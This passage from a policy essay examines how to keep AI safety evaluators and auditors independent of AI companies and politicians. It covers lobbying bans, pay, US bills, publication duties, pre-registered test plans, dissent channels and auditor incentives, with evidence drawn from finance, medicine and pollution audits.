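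The best evidence on how officials respond to such rules comes from Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, who studied the payroll records of American federal employees. The one-year lobbying ban applies to most senior staff once their base pay reaches a threshold, currently a little under $200,000. The researchers found an unusually large number of salaries just below it. In agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent dealings with powerful organisations, they estimated that about a third of the officials concerned were holding their pay down, giving up around 5% of what they could have earned. These officials also tended to write fewer and less costly rules.

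Officials value their future in industry enough to make sacrifices for it, and even a mild ban on industry jobs matters to them. But the ban also led some capable people to avoid senior posts. If an AI institute set a similar threshold, its best evaluators might not want to lead teams.

Recusal, in which an official steps back from decisions about a particular company, deals with existing ties but not with ties an official hopes to form. It is a small restriction for a junior evaluator who used to work at one company, but a larger one for a director, who would have to stay out of decisions about one of the most important firms her institute tests. Recusal also doesn't address an objection that Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy raised in the dispute over Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Brake argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI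 policy to a company can weaken the state's position in later arguments with it.

### Higher pay and longer contracts

Higher pay reduces what an evaluator would gain by leaving. In the worked example, offending a company cost the evaluator an expected £22,500. If the government paid her £185,000 instead of £110,000, that cost would halve to £11,250. Giving 100 technical staff the same raise would cost about £7.5 million a year before pensions, roughly 11% of the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million budget.

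The pay rise is affordable, but as a way to reduce bias it is worth the money only if the favour hypothesis is right. If companies reward strictness instead, it halves an evaluator's reward for being strict. Under either hypothesis, it would help the institute recruit and keep people.

The two main bills before or drafted for Congress would give the Commerce Secretary special hiring powers to pay technical experts up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. Anyone earning that much would be well above the threshold that Kalmenovitz and his colleagues studied, and so would come under the one-year lobbying ban. The ban would mildly deter the specialists whom the higher pay is meant to attract.

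Another way around civil-service pay limits is to put evaluators outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a government-funded research centre run by an outside organisation, and argues that it could recruit from the same pools as industry. But its staff would not be federal employees, so the criminal statute on former officials wouldn't apply to them unless Congress extended it.

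Longer contracts may be cheaper than higher pay. If evaluators, like credit analysts, tend to do favours near the end of a job, a longer contract would make that period a smaller share of their time. The last year is half of a two-year contract but only a fifth of a five-year one. The drawback is that fewer people would arrive with fresh knowledge from the companies, and some who would accept a "tour of duty" might refuse a five-year commitment. Nobody has tested this on evaluators.

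### The bills in Congress

The US House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the American institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, into law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is more ambitious. The table compares the drafts of 16 June and 2 June.

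| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money authorised | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | $100m a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Location | Inside NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Authority | Voluntary testing, no regulatory power | Licenses outside auditors and can order extra audits |
| Specially paid experts | At most 15 | No limit |
| Director | Appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Appointed by the Commerce Secretary |
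| Publishing test results | Optional | No duty; periodic summaries of audits |
| Ends | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

The smaller bill is further along. The House Science Committee approved a version of it on 25 June, a week after its introduction, and AIP's bill-tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later action. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, told members that he supported more than $20 million a year but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill, according to Roll Call.

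The larger draft stalled over a separate provision that would override many state laws on AI development. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said these could include three states' laws on the most advanced models. Most Democrats thought the override too broad, and Transformer reported that this had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since introduced parts of it separately. One part, the FRONTIER Act, covers oversight of the most advanced models and was introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still waiting there. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

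Transformer argued that putting the institute into law would help protect it from political influence and from a hostile administration. That is partly right, because a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. The smaller bill would also give its director the right to join White House talks on AI policy and send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Those rights would have helped in June 2026, when officials made decisions about Anthropic's models with little regard to the institute's tests.

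But the protection has large gaps. The smaller bill doesn't limit the secretary's power to dismiss the director. Under it, the director "may" publish but doesn't have to, so the instruction that halted reports in June would have been just as easy to give. The legal basis would also expire after five years, so if the bill passed before January, that basis would lapse before the last year of authorised funding ended.

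Both texts also forbid the institute to publish information a company has supplied, unless the company consents, and forbid any government to use that information to regulate the company. This should make companies more willing to share secrets, but it could also make the institute more dependent on them for access. A company might argue that results from testing its private model count as information it supplied, which would let it veto their publication.

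A Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would directly address evaluators' dependence on developers for access to models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and make it compulsory for developers above a set level of computing power. Evaluators there would not have to worry that a harsh report might lose them access to the next model. But the bill would also give the federal government much more control over which models reach the market, which is one reason Congress has found voluntary testing easier to support.

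### Protection from dismissal

A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would make a director less exposed to political pressure, but in the United States that protection may be weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that Supreme Court decisions, including one about President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, will significantly erode neutral oversight by independent agencies. If so, Congress probably couldn't stop a president from removing the head of a testing institute.

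Congress could still require an explanation, but such requirements have a poor record too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. That September a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

Britain has fewer legal obstacles. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes forecasts that can embarrass the Treasury, has its own statute. The chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its leaders without the consent of a committee of MPs. Parliament could give the AI Security Institute the same arrangement. Ministers could then no longer reorganise it quickly, as they did in July 2026 when they moved it to the Cabinet Office.

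### Money that doesn't depend on each year's politics

The Great American AI Act draft has two provisions to ease budget pressure. Money from Congress would stay available until the institute had spent it, so a late budget would do less harm. The institute could also charge fees to the auditors it licensed and to AI companies with revenue above $500 million. The fees would go into a separate account that the director could spend from without further approval from Congress.

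The FDA renegotiates the terms of the drug industry's fees with companies every five years. The director would instead set the AI fees by regulation and couldn't collect more than the institute's costs. But the scheme would expire after three years, giving the companies that paid a strong reason to lobby over its renewal. Few companies would pay the fees. If five of them supplied $100 million a year between them, each would provide about a fifth of the budget, and many evaluators could lose their jobs if one company sued over the fee.

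An assured income doesn't guarantee independence, as the Federal Reserve's changes of approach under different presidents showed. A smaller but steadier budget from taxpayers, agreed for five years at a time, would avoid reliance on companies, but legislators would give up one of their usual ways of correcting an institute that was doing its job badly.

### A duty to publish by a set date

A duty to publish would address the stage at which known findings are most easily kept from the public. The institute might have to publish a summary within 90 days of a model's release, whether or not the results were flattering. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker, but they would have to publish the title of the withheld report, the reason for withholding it and a date for reviewing the decision. A committee of legislators with security clearance could read the withheld material.

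The fixed date would help evaluators as well as readers. Evaluators may offend a company if they choose to publish an embarrassing finding, and a date fixed by law would make that choice for them. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in many companies' software, works roughly this way, giving a company 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Project Zero reported that companies took about 52 days on average to fix flaws in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Other things were improving too, so the deadline may not explain the whole gain.

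Legal duties work less well when nobody enforces them. American law requires many clinical trials to report results within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that, of more than 4,000 trials due to report, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had reported at all. The regulator could have imposed fines but had not. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office took its reports off the public web despite its legal duty to publish.

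An AI institute that can't compel testing may mainly risk losing access to models if it has to publish its results. A company might decline a test if it knew a summary would be published, and the public would then learn less than it does now. A publication duty is therefore much safer alongside compulsory testing. If testing stays voluntary, governments could at least name any company that refused, since they wouldn't need its consent.

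### Fixing the test plan in advance

If an institute published its plan before testing began, readers could compare it with the report and see whether the institute had dropped an awkward test. Medicine offers evidence for this approach. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Better treatments may have made further gains harder to find, but much of the fall probably happened because researchers could no longer choose their main outcome afterwards.

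AI testing has an extra difficulty because a company could train its model on a published test plan. Evaluators could publish the test topics immediately, give the questions to an auditor under seal, and release the questions once they are no longer used. NIST already keeps some test material secret for a similar reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that measures AI models on data their developers haven't seen.

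Choosing some tests at random from a long list would limit a manager's power to drop the ones a minister dislikes, and would cost little. Random selection cannot include a test that nobody dared to put on the list. Letting outsiders, such as universities and other countries' institutes, add tests to the list might help.

### Dissent and second opinions

Evaluators who think a summary is too mild need a formal way to object. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets any employee file a "differing professional opinion". A panel must review it, and the employee can appeal and ask the agency to make the file public. No study seems to have measured how often these opinions change a decision, but a written dissent can be useful even when the agency rejects it. For example, outsiders could read why the FDA's own statisticians had objected to aducanumab.

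American law also protects federal employees who reveal the censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe that it breaks the law or creates a serious danger to the public. A risk rating of "moderate" where an evaluator would have written "high" may not meet that test. The protection also depends on officials whom the president can remove. The Office of Special Counsel handles such complaints, and Trump dismissed its head in February 2025. After the 737 MAX crashes, aviation reforms gave company delegates a direct contact at the regulator. An AI institute could similarly give its staff a named contact on a legislative committee.

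A second institute can expose an error that no one inside the first would report, as federal examiners' ratings exposed the leniency of state bank examiners. The British and American institutes could test a model separately and exchange conclusions only after each had written its own. This would double the computing cost and require permission from both governments, and the White House briefly withdrew its permission in September 2026.

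Safety checks help only if the company can't choose who does them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied credit ratings, which the firm issuing a bond usually pays for. As the agency Fitch gained market share, the established agencies' ratings rose and became less informative. Adding another AI safety evaluator could have the same effect if companies can pick it for its leniency.

### Auditors whom the companies hire

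This problem applies to the auditors promised under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) described the accord as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are set.

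These auditors will be independent of ministers and may see far more inside a company than an evaluator does, but the company hires them and can replace them. This can make a soft report more profitable than a harsh one. As a hypothetical example, suppose an audit firm has five clients, each worth $5 million a year for three years. If a harsh report carries a 20% chance of losing one client, its expected cost is $3 million. If a soft report hides a danger and carries a 2% chance of being exposed and destroying the firm's entire $75 million business, its expected cost is only $1.5 million. If someone rechecked enough audits to raise that chance to 10%, the soft report's expected cost would rise to $7.5 million, and the harsh report would be more profitable.

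Under the Great American AI Act draft, large developers would have to retain a licensed auditor and give it unredacted records. The auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its sources of funding and sign a statement that its report left out nothing material. The institute could order a repeat audit, and would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Developers would still choose which licensed auditor to retain. Some in the industry think the plan already goes too far, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic on its "aggressive auditing regime".

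The Federation of American Scientists' September 2026 memo proposes taking away that choice by creating a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that joined the scheme, and assign an auditor to each audit. Unusually good evidence for this design comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean, and the factories went on to cut their pollution.

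AI audits are harder to check than smokestack readings. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's safety plan is adequate. The Federation's scheme would also be voluntary, whereas Gujarat's factories had to undergo audits. A company that disliked its assigned auditors could leave, and the clearinghouse would lose its fee. The government could fix this by making the scheme compulsory or by buying AI only from companies that joined.

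Other proposals would also make auditors financially independent of the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a shared fund, with eligibility rules for assessors and a requirement that two people check important work. The Decoder reported that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage to promote outside audits, had raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees. Brundage hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits. Demand from insurers would probably do more for auditors' independence than a code of conduct, because insurers have to pay for accidents and would want strict auditors.

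### Where the remedies collide

Some of these rules would undermine others if a government adopted them all. Long bans on company jobs make it harder to hire the people whose skills the institute needs most, and higher pay only partly offsets this. A one-year ban deters recruits much less, but it also does less to stop evaluators doing favours for companies, because a company can wait a year for someone it wants. A short ban limited to the companies an evaluator has recently tested, with paid leave while it lasts, looks like the best compromise. Paying 20 leavers £110,000 each would cost £2.2 million a year, about 3% of the UK institute's budget.

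The conflict between insulating evaluators from political pressure and keeping them under democratic control is harder to settle with money. If ministers can't dismiss an institute's director or cut its budget, they can't punish it for an unwelcome finding, but they also can't do much if it spends five years on the risks that interested its founders and neglects the ones voters face. In spring 2026 the governments wanted evaluators to concentrate on hacking because of Anthropic's model Mythos, which was a reasonable request from elected officials.

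The Bank of England's relationship with the government is one model for dividing work between ministers and AI evaluators. The government sets the inflation target in a public letter, and the Bank decides what interest rate will meet it. The Treasury can overrule the Bank in an extreme emergency, but it has to put the order before Parliament, and it has never used this power. Under a similar arrangement for AI testing, a minister could tell evaluators in writing to put cyberattacks ahead of political persuasion, and could suspend publication in an emergency. Evaluators would choose the tests and report the results, and any order to suspend publication would itself be public.
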